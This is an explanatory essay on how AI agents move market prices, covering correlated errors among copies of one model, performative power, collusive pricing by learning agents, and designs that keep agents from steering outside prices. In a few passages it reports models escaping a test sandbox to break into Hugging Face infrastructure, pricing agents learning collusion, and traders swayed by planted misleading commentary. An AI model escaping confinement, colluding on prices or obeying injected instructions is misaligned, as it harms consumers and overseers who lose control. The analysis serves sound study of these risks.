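Data centres move the price of capacity in PJM because together they need so much of it. Copies of one AI system can also move a price as a group, because their shared training can lead them to make the same mistakes. If copies of one system buy fish for 10,000 restaurants, each copy orders a few boxes and barely affects the price, just as a human buyer would. But when one copy misjudges next week's demand, many of the others probably misjudge it in the same direction.

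### Errors that do not average out

Suppose that each copy's order differs from the right amount by a random error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two copies have correlation r. The variance of the sum of N errors contains σ² once for each copy and rσ² once for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of copies. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

σ² × [1/N + r(1 − 1/N)].

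If the copies' errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/N, as with Gabaix's equal-sized firms. If r is above 0, the variance never falls below rσ², however many copies there are. We can also ask how many independent buyers would have the same average error as N copies:

| Copies | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
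| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.4 |

If the errors of a million copies have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, they average out no better than the errors of about ten independent buyers. This correlation can arise when only a tenth of the variance of each copy's error comes from something all the copies share. Someone who tested a single copy would probably not notice the shared part.

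Suppose the 10,000 restaurants buy half of the whiting in a market, and each copy's order is typically off by 20 percent. The restaurants' total order is then typically off by 0.2 percent if the errors are independent, and by 6.3 percent if r = 0.1. If the elasticity of supply is 0.1 and the other buyers' elasticity of demand is 0.5, the earlier formula for a large buyer gives price movements of about 0.3 percent with independent errors and 9 percent with r = 0.1.

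If the same restaurants bought only 1 percent of the fish, the price would move by about 0.1 percent even with r = 0.1. To judge how large a group of copies is, we therefore need to know both their combined share of the market and how similar their errors are.

### When mistakes by AI buyers leave prices alone

An AI agent that shops for someone will sometimes choose things that person doesn't want. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, distinguish two harms. The person gets the wrong goods, and if many agents make mistakes, prices may stop reflecting what people want. The second harm does not occur if each consumer has only a small effect on prices and the agents' mistakes are independent and average to zero.

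In the fish example, each copy has a small effect on the price and its errors average to zero, but the copies' errors are not independent of each other. Errors that don't average to zero are a separate problem. If every copy ordered 5 percent too much on average, the total would be about 5 percent too high however many copies there were, even with r = 0.

A market can work well when traders' mistakes are independent. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a well-known 1993 study by Gode and Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random but could not trade at a loss. The simulated market allocated goods almost as efficiently as one with human traders. The bids were unintelligent, but nothing pushed their errors in the same direction.

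Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents could be biased towards certain marketplaces, or that a third party could manipulate their choices. If a seller finds a phrase that persuades one copy of an AI system, it will probably persuade all the other copies too. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, and consumers lose even though the platforms and sellers have made no agreement.

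Distortions can also benefit consumers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which agents' mistakes lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

Agents can also cause trouble without making mistakes. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of job applications. When applying takes almost no effort, each person has good reason to apply for more jobs, and many firms now report several times as many applications as in earlier years. Similarly, if every copy of an AI system correctly identifies the cheapest fishmonger in town, he will quickly sell out.

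### How similar are the copies?

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured r in a simulated prediction market, where copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, bought shares in the answers to questions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The equivalent number stayed close to 1.4 whether the market had 5 copies or 40, and a market of ten copies was no more accurate than a single copy.

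Part of the similarity comes from a late stage of training that makes a model favour the answers people prefer. For one model of the same size, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The correlation between different companies' models was only about 0.40, so adding a second model improved the market more than adding any number of copies of the first. But the questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may have made the correlations higher than they would be for questions such as next week's demand for fish.

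Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, compared seven models in 64 trading scenarios. They measured the part of each model's trade that a simple response to mispricing could not explain. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across more models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models. More capable models were more alike, and whether the same company had made them made no significant difference. Seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the link with capability needs testing on more models.

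*The Subjectivity of Monoculture (2026)* warns that such estimates can shrink almost to zero if the analyst chooses a different standard for what independent answers would look like. For example, many models will get a hard question wrong, and an analyst can reasonably decide that this isn't excessive agreement. The choice of standard matters for working out what makes the models similar, but it matters less for prices. If all the buyers in a fish market misjudge demand for a holiday weekend, the price moves whether the cause is their training or the difficulty of the forecast.

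Human traders also make similar mistakes, often because they imitate each other. A survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), reports Federal Reserve experiments in which language models imitated others less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This suggests that imitation is less of a concern with language models, but two copies of one system can still make the same mistake for the same reason without imitating each other.

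There is some evidence from real markets. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examines live trading recommendations from several language models and finds that they shared a bias towards optimism, so their errors were neither independent nor zero on average. It also cites a study that found orders for shares in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT came out. We would expect this if investors were relying on the same few models, though other things also changed in those years.

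### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes what it forecasts. Suppose the price of a box of whiting is going to rise by $2 this week, and an AI system that advises many restaurants predicts this correctly. The restaurants stock up, and every dollar of predicted increase adds 50 cents to the actual one. The price therefore rises by $3. If the system learns from this, it predicts $3 the next time the same conditions occur, and the price rises by $3.50. The predictions approach the value at which

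x = 2 + 0.5x,

which is $4. The forecast is then exactly right, and it has caused half of the rise. Good forecasts are therefore no evidence that a forecaster leaves the market alone.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a company can change its users' behaviour through its algorithms. Let z(u) describe what user u does now, and let z_f(u) describe what the same user would do if the company took action f, such as changing its recommendations. Performative power is

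P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist is a measure of how different the two behaviours are and E is the expected value.

Suppose there are 100 restaurants and we measure behaviour in kilograms of whiting ordered per week. App A serves 80 of them and, by changing its recommendations, could alter each one's order by at most 2 kilograms. App B serves 20 and could alter each order by up to 15 kilograms. Averaged over all 100 restaurants, A's performative power is 80 × 2 / 100 = 1.6 kilograms and B's is 20 × 15 / 100 = 3 kilograms. B has more power over the market even though A's market share is four times as large. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that great power over the whole market requires both a large share and a strong influence on the platform's users.

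Competition can also remove this power altogether. In one of Hardt and colleagues' theoretical models, two companies that offer perfect substitutes have no performative power, because users can switch instead of adapting to either one.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that a company with little performative power gains little by trying to steer people rather than fitting its model to existing data and treating their behaviour as given. They compare the second approach to being a price taker. P measures how much one actor's actions change its surroundings, as Kyle's λ measures how much a trader's orders move the price.

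This measure doesn't require anyone to decide where one market ends and another begins. It can also reveal large actors that market shares miss. Suppose 50 shopping apps each have 2 percent of the market and all use the same language model. None of the apps looks large, but a single update by the model's developer could change what all their customers buy.

The measure's result depends on which actions and kinds of behaviour the investigator includes. It also describes only what a company could deliberately bring about, so it misses price movements that copies with correlated errors can cause without anyone deciding to.

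### Simulated markets full of language models

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) simulated a stock market in which all the traders were language models. In most runs, 20 copies of the same model each started with 100 units of cash and 4 shares and traded for 20 rounds. Cash earned 5 percent interest per round, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. A share was therefore worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout, and the traders had enough information to calculate this.

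Results varied widely across the 14 models. With copies of DeepSeek V3, the price was almost always 14. With copies of GPT-4o Mini, it was typically off by about 10, an error of more than 70 percent. Versions from the same developer could also differ widely. The price was off by about 11 with Llama 3.1 70B and by about 0.2 with its successor, Llama 3.3 70B. If half of a real market used one model, an upgrade could therefore change how the market behaves overnight, for better or worse.

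Ouyang and Sui also mixed two models in equal numbers. Some mixed markets were more accurate than markets with only the worse model, but others were just as inaccurate. Prompts written to suppress particular biases made bubbles smaller, and prompts written to encourage those biases made bubbles larger.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results say little about which current models would cause bubbles.

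In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues mixed copies of a language model with traders who bought and sold at random. The true value of the asset began at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. As the copies' share of the market grew, the price followed the true value more closely. Their similarity helped here because they all pushed the price toward the true value.

The researchers then gave every trader the same misleading commentary, claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. Now the price became less accurate as the language models' share grew. When they made up the whole market, the average error was five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent under neutral commentary.

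The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow instructions. It compares them only with random traders, which don't respond to commentary, and human investors might have been misled too. But the experiment does show that the same group of copies can stabilise or destabilise a market, depending on the information they share.

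Somebody could profit by supplying that information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes another simulation, in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The program learned to manipulate a trader who followed the feed's mood, and raised its own profit by about 50 percent.

### Two effects on what prices reveal

Even traders who make excellent forecasts can change how useful prices are to others. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) compares an investor who visits a supplier and learns that orders are strong with one whose AI finds a pattern in published reports. Both may trade profitably, but only the first investor adds a new fact to the price.

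An investor's trades respond to a private clue in proportion to β/(γv), where β is how much the clue changes the forecast, v is the uncertainty that remains and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. Suppose γ is 1 and the clue has a noise variance of 1. The share's payoff depends on the company's condition and on unpredictable luck, which has a variance of 1. The variance of the company's condition is 4 with simple analysis of public reports and 1 with better AI.

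| | Simple analysis | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| β | 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80 | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 |
| v | 0.80 + 1 = 1.80 | 0.50 + 1 = 1.50 |
| Response to the clue, β/v | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Lower uncertainty encourages the investor to take larger positions, but the clue is now worth less, and this second effect is stronger. Less private information therefore reaches the price. At the same time, investors with weaker tools learn more from the price, because it contains some of the AI's analysis.

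Shimao proves that both effects can occur together in a competitive market, under stated assumptions about signals and forecasts. In a numerical version, wider use of advanced AI reduces the new information in prices by about 13 percent, while less capable observers get about 36 percent more from them. In a simulation with trained neural networks, the effects are smaller but in the same directions, and wider adoption also cuts the benefit of upgrading to better AI by 44 percent, since the price already reveals much of what the better AI would find.

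Investors who don't upgrade still train their forecasts on prices that other people's AI has changed. In one of the numerical examples, these investors account for much of the further loss of private information.

Shimao also used American data on 58,807 quarterly company results. Current market information, such as the share price, reduced the forecast error of a simple model by 0.60 percent and that of a richer model by 0.14 percent. This supports one step of the argument, that weaker forecasters learn more from prices. It does not show that AI trading has already changed how informative American share prices are. If AI trading does so in future, it will affect lenders and companies as well as investors, because they also use share prices to judge business conditions.

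### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can use AI too. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the idea that independent pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high emerged around 2015, and a 2020 paper by Calvano and co-authors made it a subject of heated discussion. In the 2020 paper's simulation, sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates by trial and error how much profit each price will eventually bring. The programs didn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude, but they learned to charge more than competing sellers normally would.

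High prices can last when sellers lose more than they gain by undercutting each other. Suppose two fishmongers each earn $80 a day at a price of $8. If one undercuts his rival, he earns $120 that day, but the rival then cuts prices too and both earn $50 a day. He gains $40 once and loses $30 on every later day, so after three days he is worse off. A program can learn from such experience to leave the price at $8.

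Hadfield and Koh discuss a less strategic explanation, that the programs explore too little. A program may try a low price a few times, get poor results by chance and never try it again. In one of the studies they cite, forcing the programs to explore more pushed prices back towards the competitive level. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) argues theoretically that sellers can also end up charging above the competitive level if they repeatedly estimate demand with a wrong model and then choose the best price according to that model.

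Language models have also settled on high prices in laboratory experiments. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that they could be easier to use than Q-learning because they come already trained and follow instructions in ordinary language. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a developer could sell competing firms agents that happen to be good at keeping prices high, in which case the firms would never need to speak to each other.

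The field evidence concerns older pricing software. Hadfield and Koh cite a study of German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017, and other researchers have studied American rental housing. These studies suggest that algorithms can raise prices in practice, but don't establish whether the sellers' programs learned to collude as Calvano's did.

### How much AI agents buy and trade

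AI agents still accounted for a tiny share of shopping at the end of 2026. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is roughly 0.05 percent of the $40 billion Stripe processed in total over the same days in 2025. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts the share at one order in 6,150, or 0.016 percent. Agents seem to place larger orders than people do, which may explain some of the difference between the two percentages. Forter, a company that sells services to online shops, saw an average of $218 for agent orders and $98 for direct purchases on its network.

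Orders placed by AI agents have grown fast, though from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many as in the previous peak season. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, the head of the marketing firm Accenture Song puts the agents' share of American purchases over the Black Friday and Cyber Monday weekend below 1 percent and says it could reach 10 percent in 2027.

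Counting only the purchases that AI systems make may understate their influence, because more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose. A chatbot that recommends a pair of shoes can affect the market even if a person pays for them. Measuring that effect, as performative power requires, would mean estimating what shoppers would have bought without the recommendation.

Nobody seems to know what share of trades in financial markets AI agents make. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the firms in a survey were using generative AI in production, but professional traders in St. Clair (2026) described agentic traders as "a long way off". *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had measured herding among agents in live trading. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial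 Policy Committee, has warned that such agents could collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026), but the evidence for this comes mainly from simulations.

Small investors have moved faster. The American brokerage Robinhood (2026) says that more than 150,000 customers opened accounts for AI agents between May and September. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), the company then announced agents inside its own app and lets customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models for them.

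If 150,000 accounts were split equally between two models, and their errors had the correlations that Begin and colleagues found (about 0.7 within a model and 0.4 between models), the average correlation would be 0.55. The accounts' errors would then average out like those of about two independent traders. Customers set their own strategies, which should make their agents less alike. When Begin and colleagues gave copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, which is still equivalent to fewer than three independent traders. Whether such errors would move a share price depends on how much of the trading in that share comes from these accounts, which Robinhood has not disclosed.

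## Does scale defeat confinement to one market?

AI agents still place very few of the world's orders, so the effects of much wider use have to be inferred from theory and from other large actors. According to one argument, a widely used AI system cannot stay inside one market, even if its owners give it a goal that concerns only that market. The argument has five premises:

1. A market is a separate domain only while an actor's effects outside it are small or do not return.
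2. An AI system that is useful enough for many people to adopt becomes large.
3. Its results inside the market then depend on outside prices, incomes and rules that it can move.
4. A system that selects actions by their outcomes, and models this dependence, has reason to steer those outside prices, incomes and rules.
5. Limiting the system's goal to one market therefore does not limit what it steers.

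Premises 1 to 3 concern effects, and they apply just as well to a data centre or a fleet of lorries. They could be true even if premises 4 and 5, which concern aims, are false.

### An egg buyer for one retailer and for fifty

Suppose a country has 100 identical retailers, and an AI agent buys eggs for one of them. A retailer that buys q thousand crates a week earns another 10 − q dollars from one more crate. This amount falls as q rises because the retailer has to lower its shelf price to sell more. Farmers sell at cost, which is $2 a crate plus feed. Hens eat much of the country's grain, so feed gets more expensive as egg production grows. The feed for each crate costs $1 for every thousand crates that the average retailer buys a week.

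If all retailers treat the price of eggs as given, they buy until 10 − q = 2 + q. Each then buys 4,000 crates at $6 a crate, of which $4 pays for feed, and earns $8,000 a week.

The agent's job is to buy eggs, and the price of feed is outside its domain. Suppose the agent organises deliveries better and saves its customer $1 a crate. The customer buys more eggs, and feed costs rise by half a cent a crate. If the agent does the same for 50 retailers, it unintentionally raises feed costs by 25 cents a crate, or about 6 percent. Pig farmers then also pay 6 percent more for feed, and each of the other 50 retailers loses about $970 a week.

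If there is no saving on deliveries and the agent instead works out how its orders affect the cost of feed, it buys fewer eggs to keep feed cheap, while the other retailers still take the price as given.

| | Crates per customer | Feed cost per crate | Customer's weekly profit | Other retailers' weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the feed price as given | 4,000 | $4.00 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
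| Agent steers it for 1 retailer | 3,980 | $4.00 | $8,000.20 | $8,000.40 |
| Agent steers it for 50 retailers | 3,200 | $3.73 | $8,533 | $9,102 |

Steering is worth 20 cents a week to the customer if the agent has only one, and $533 a week to each customer if it has 50. If the agent serves a share s of all retailers, each customer gains 8s²/(4 − s²) thousand dollars a week, so doubling a small share roughly quadruples the gain. The agent's goal, the highest profit on eggs, is the same whether it has one customer or 50.

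In the similar result about performative power, Hardt and colleagues show that steering people can reduce a company's prediction error by at most 4LP, where P is the company's performative power and L is the most that its error can change when people's behaviour changes by one unit. A small system may have a reason to steer, but it would lose almost no accuracy by not doing so.

### Does a useful system become large?

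A kind of software can be very popular without any one system being large. If five rival agents serve ten retailers each, an agent that steers while the others don't gains only about $20 a week per customer. Competition can also arrive quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, written for the August 2026 meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier notes that Chinese models such as Kimi K3 came close to the best Western ones at a fraction of the cost. He also notes that AI providers can lose their pricing power abruptly.

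Competition among agents weakens each one's incentive to steer the market much more than it reduces their combined effects. Five agents that each save their customers $1 a crate still raise feed costs by 25 cents if together they serve half of all retailers. PJM's capacity price rose in the same way, although many competing companies owned the data centres. Hardt and colleagues show that the performative power of colluding firms adds up, so the five agents would regain the incentive of a single large one if they colluded. Agents with correlated errors can move a price together even without colluding.

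Divided ownership also makes steering harder. The agent's 50 customers are separate businesses, and each would rather have the others cut their orders than cut its own. A retailer that left the agent and ordered as much as it liked would earn about $520 a week more, because it would still benefit from the cheaper feed. Cartels have the same problem. An agent that steers by buying less may therefore lose customers, unless they are tied to it or don't notice.

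Supply also adjusts. Suppose farmers plant enough extra grain that another thousand crates per retailer raises feed costs by 10 cents instead of a dollar. If eggs still cost $6 when every retailer buys 4,000 crates, the gain from steering for 50 retailers falls from $533 a week per retailer to about $17.

The second premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. A useful system becomes large where supply is slow, rivals are few and customers find it hard to leave. But supply can stay slow for a long time, as the wait for gas turbines in PJM shows.

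### Effects that do not come back

A system can also be large and have almost nothing at stake outside its market. Suppose the egg agent replaces two human buyers at each of its 50 retailers. Each buyer earned $1,000 a week and spent $5 of it on eggs. Together, the 100 buyers lose $100,000 a week in income. Even if they all stop eating eggs, egg sales fall by only $500 a week, and the agent's customers bear about half of that loss. A forecast of the egg market can leave out the buyers' incomes, and an agent that maximises egg profits has practically no reason to care about them.

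*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this for a whole sector. Several identical firms decide how many of their workers to replace with AI, and the workers spend part of their income on the sector's products. A firm that automates keeps the full cost saving but bears only a fraction of the resulting loss of demand, and its rivals bear the rest.

Suppose automating one job saves a firm $100 a week and costs the sector $200 in lost profit on sales. With ten equal firms, the firm that automates bears only $20 of that loss and comes out $80 ahead. If all ten firms do the same, each saves $100 and loses $200. In the model, automating is the best choice for each firm whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement to hold back would collapse. A tax on automation equal to the demand loss that firms ignore would solve the problem, while a tax on capital income would not change how much firms automate.

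With these numbers, a single firm that owned the whole sector would keep the worker because it would bear the full $200 loss. Bearing more of the loss it causes can therefore restrain a large actor. The ten smaller firms do more damage because each bears so little of the loss it causes.

This exposes a weakness in the first premise, which treats "small" and "do not return" as alternatives. Either condition is enough for an accurate forecast of the egg market. But large effects that don't return are still felt outside it, so the domain is confined in the sense that matters to a pig farmer or a dismissed buyer only if the effects are small. The third premise needs a similar qualification. A large system influences many outside prices and incomes, but its own results may depend noticeably on only a few of them.

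### What large firms have done

The history of large firms supports both sides. In the 1870s Standard Oil used its dominance of American oil refining to obtain secret discounts from railways. Its business was selling oil, but freight was an important cost, and it was a big enough customer to influence what it paid. The fourth premise predicts this kind of steering. Lobbying increases after mergers, which suggests that companies also try to steer rules. Brunnermeier mentions railways and other network monopolies as examples of how long regulators can take to catch up.

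General Motors and Walmart grew very large but still employed too few Americans to have much reason to try to influence national wages. Novo Nordisk had little commercial reason to try to influence the Danish economy, because few of its customers are Danish.

Large firms thus seem to steer the outside prices and rules that matter to their profits and leave most others alone. AI systems might behave somewhat differently because they can work out small indirect effects with less effort. A manager would probably not spend an afternoon on a plan to save $20 a week on feed, but software could look for thousands of such savings. If we judge by experience with human managers, we may therefore underestimate how much an AI system would steer outside prices and rules.

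### Training a system to treat outside prices as fixed

The firms in Neary's model take wages and national income as given because they are too small to affect them. A designer could build an AI system to take outside prices as given even when it can affect them. Researchers have already developed bidding algorithms for grid batteries, which buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. *A Learning-based Optimal Market Bidding Strategy for Price-Maker Energy Storage* (2021) describes some algorithms that treat the battery as a price taker and others that allow for its effect on the price.

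*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method for doing this. It uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a single decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path leads from its action through that variable to its reward. In the egg example, the path runs from the order through the price of feed to profit.

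Their method removes this path from the reward calculation by scoring each action as if the protected variable had the value it would have had under some default action. One of their examples of a protected variable is the market price of an asset, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal manipulation.

In the egg example, the method scores every order as if feed cost $4, its price when the agent orders the usual amount. Ordering 3,200 crates for each customer then scores $7,680, and ordering 4,000 scores $8,000. The agent picks 4,000, although ordering 3,200 for all 50 retailers would actually earn them $8,533 each. The owners give up $533 per customer so that the agent has no reason to influence the price of feed.

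An agent trained this way can still respond to outside changes. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Their agent takes the long path unless the person falls in for some other reason. Similarly, the egg agent would buy more if a good harvest made feed cheaper.

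However, the method doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues also tested it on a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The method reduced the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, but some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. Likewise, the egg agent that saves $1 a crate on deliveries raises the price of feed by 6 percent whether or not it has any reason to.

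Designers also have to estimate what the outside price would have been. For effects over more than one time step, experiments alone generally cannot establish that price, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. Assuming that feed would have stayed at last month's price is simple, but it gives a poor estimate if the price would have changed a lot anyway.

### Which behaviour does realised profit reward?

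Even if engineers train an agent to ignore its influence on outside prices, the company may later choose among versions of it by profit, which can favour versions that exploit that influence.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated the problem using simple learning programs that considered only their immediate results. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers, and zero was the best immediate prediction for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict later. Programs did not learn this trick in ordinary training. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this added selection, programs often learned the trick, although the measure of success was the same.

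Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from a change it had made earlier. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated recommendation system.

A company adds the same kind of second layer when it keeps whichever version of its agent earned the most last quarter. Which version it keeps depends on how it compares them. Suppose a new version orders 3,200 crates. If the company tries it at one retailer while the rest order as usual, that retailer earns about $7,690, less than the usual $8,000, and the company drops the version. If the company tries it at all 50 retailers for a quarter, each earns $8,533 and the company keeps it. Selecting on realised profit therefore favours price taking in the first test and steering in the second.

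Comparing the agent's customers with other retailers would again favour price taking. When the agent steers for 50 retailers, the others earn $9,102, more than its customers do, so a retailer that copies whoever earns most will stop holding back.

Economists have studied this with firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms make a product for $1 a unit, and customers will buy Q units at a price of 11 − Q dollars. If both act as price takers, each produces 5 units, the price is $1 and neither makes a profit. If one firm cuts its output to 2.5 units, the most profitable response to the other's 5, the price rises to $3.50. The firm that cut its output makes a profit of $6.25, but the other makes $12.50. If firms copy the higher earner, both go back to producing 5 units.

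*Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) lets firms change the rule they use to choose output, as well as the output itself. Firms can either copy the most profitable output or choose the best response to the other firms, and they judge a rule by its average past profit. A firm that has copied others for a long time has earned little, because competition kept the price low. A firm that has just switched to best responses can therefore have a higher average, even if it currently earns less. In the long run, all firms can end up as price takers, or all can end up taking their influence on the price into account. If firms make mistakes about rules as often as about output, many other levels of output can also last.

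Price taking can therefore survive selection on profit, but a company can't rely on that. It is safer to use the same adjusted score, with outside prices held at their default values, both in training and when later deciding which version to keep.

Even then, the trained system might not pursue the goal its designers scored it on. In Brunnermeier's example, a trading system trained on data from decades of falling interest rates may learn simply to hold long-term bonds, and keep holding them when rates rise. He also points out that many agents built on language models don't maximise a single score, because instructions, permissions and monitoring also shape their behaviour. The fourth premise applies most directly to programs that learn from profit alone, and less directly to a language model that follows a purchasing manual.

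### Narrow goals and the means to pursue them

A narrow goal does not by itself limit what a system steers. Brunnermeier describes an extreme case that OpenAI reported in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. It had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks, but it had meant to block direct internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, gained access to the internet and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for solutions to the test.

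An owner can also restrict what a system can do. For example, an egg agent that can't send messages to politicians can't lobby them to cut the tariff on grain. But it still moves the price of feed by ordering eggs, which is its job. No list of permitted actions can remove that influence unless it also limits how much the agent buys.

Trading can also influence rules. Brunnermeier describes how large investors, acting alone or together, could make the financial system so fragile that the central bank has to keep interest rates low to avoid a crisis. He presents this as a possible danger, and it is much harder to arrange than buying fewer eggs. But each step could be an ordinary trade, so a ban on lobbying might not be enough to prevent it.

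The fifth premise is therefore right that a limited goal isn't enough to limit steering. An owner can still limit it by restricting the system's actions or size, or by changing how outside prices enter its reward.

### Limits on size and on adjacent businesses

Measures to keep a market separate limit different things:

| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share cap or position limit | Size | The combined effect of several systems |
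| Price cap | Effects on one price | Shortages and effects on other prices |
| Ban on adjacent businesses | Effects through other businesses, and some reasons to steer | Effects through the actor's main business |
| Separate markets with a human fallback | Effects of a breakdown | Links between prices in the two markets |
| Training with outside prices held fixed | Aims | Side effects |
| Bounded AI | Capabilities, and effects that depend on them | Effects of ordinary work on a large scale |

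In the egg example, a cap of 10 percent on any one agent's share would cut the weekly gain from steering to about $20 per customer, down from $533. Five agents of that size could still raise the price of feed together when they save on deliveries.

In *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies*, Kell, Forshaw and McGough (2020) offer some evidence about where to set a cap. They simulated the British electricity market of 2018, with 60 companies and 1,085 power stations. One company, or several acting as one, learned how to bid, while the others bid their costs. Prices began to rise when the learning group controlled more than about 11 percent of capacity. Above roughly 35 percent, prices reached £170 to £220 per megawatt-hour, compared with £70 to £100 for smaller groups. With a price cap of £150, prices stayed at around £60 to £80 whatever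 the group's size.

These thresholds are not a general guide, as Kell and colleagues expect different numbers in other markets. The experiment used the average market price as the program's reward, as a stand-in for profit, and so trained it to raise prices, whereas a real company also cares how much electricity it sells.

Regulators who set a cap must also decide whose purchases to add together, as with the Hunts' silver accounts. Fifty retailers that use one AI agent could each stay below the cap while the agent controls half the market. Regulators would have to add up purchases by agent as well as by owner, and perhaps by underlying model if several agents use the same one. Setting the cap early would help, because a cap imposed on an actor that is already too large can force it to sell or cancel orders, and this can move the price.

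If the egg agent's owner also traded grain, the owner could bet on a fall in feed prices before the agent cut its orders. A ban on adjacent businesses such as grain trading would remove this reason to steer, although cheaper eggs would still be a reason.

The United States used such a ban on AT&T. From 1956 until the 1980s, a legal settlement largely kept the company out of the computer business, while AT&T continued to run most of the country's telephone service. A similar ban would be harder to apply to a company that sells one general-purpose AI model, because its customers may already use the model in hundreds of markets.

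### Segmented markets with a human fallback

Brunnermeier proposes splitting financial markets into separate venues, one for slow and simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If AI trading malfunctioned, people could still trade in the slower venue. He compares this to the watertight compartments of a ship.

In normal times, the proposal would make it harder to find a buyer or seller and to spread risk, because trading would be split between two smaller venues instead of happening in one place.

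In return, Brunnermeier argues, regulators could more credibly threaten to switch AI trading off. He thinks a kill switch is partly an illusion in a single market, because algorithms supply most of the offers to buy and sell. A sudden halt could leave investors unable to trade, cut off their protection against losses and trigger demands for more margin. Essential trading could instead move to a working human venue. People would also keep their trading skills, which they might lose if AI did everything.

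The separation would not protect prices very well if both venues traded the same shares. Suppose a share falls from $100 to $90 in the AI venue. Anyone with access to both venues can buy it there and sell it in the human venue for almost $100, until the prices are nearly equal. To stop this, regulators would have to prevent traders from crossing between venues, and the share would then have two prices. Separating the venues seems better at keeping some trading possible in a crisis than at containing the effects of AI trading in one venue.

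A market in which AI agents trade only with each other would have a related problem, because it can't be completely sealed and still have any value. People must be able to put resources in and take results out. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls such a market a "sandbox economy" and uses the word "permeability" for how far events in either the sandbox or the outside economy can affect the other. Rules and technical barriers can make the sandbox less permeable.

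Brunnermeier is also cautious about requiring a person to approve large trades. If approval is rarely required, the AI acts unchecked when it matters most. If people must approve trades constantly, they may stop reading the requests. And if they can't understand why the AI proposed a trade, their approval makes someone legally responsible without giving that person real control. His paper deliberately concentrates on adverse scenarios, and he thinks the advantages of AI will probably outweigh the risks.

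As a human fallback, retailers could keep a few buyers who place some of the orders themselves. These buyers would have little effect on the price of feed, but the shops could still restock if the agent failed.

### Bounded AI

Bounded AI, a proposal from 2025, tries to confine a system mainly by limiting its capabilities. The system should be very good at one kind of work and too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe. Its effects must stay within acceptable limits inside and outside its domain, and people must be able to interrupt them in time. The limits are stricter outside, where people usually have less control. To keep effects from spreading out of the domain, there must be a barrier between it and the rest of the world, or no channel between them.

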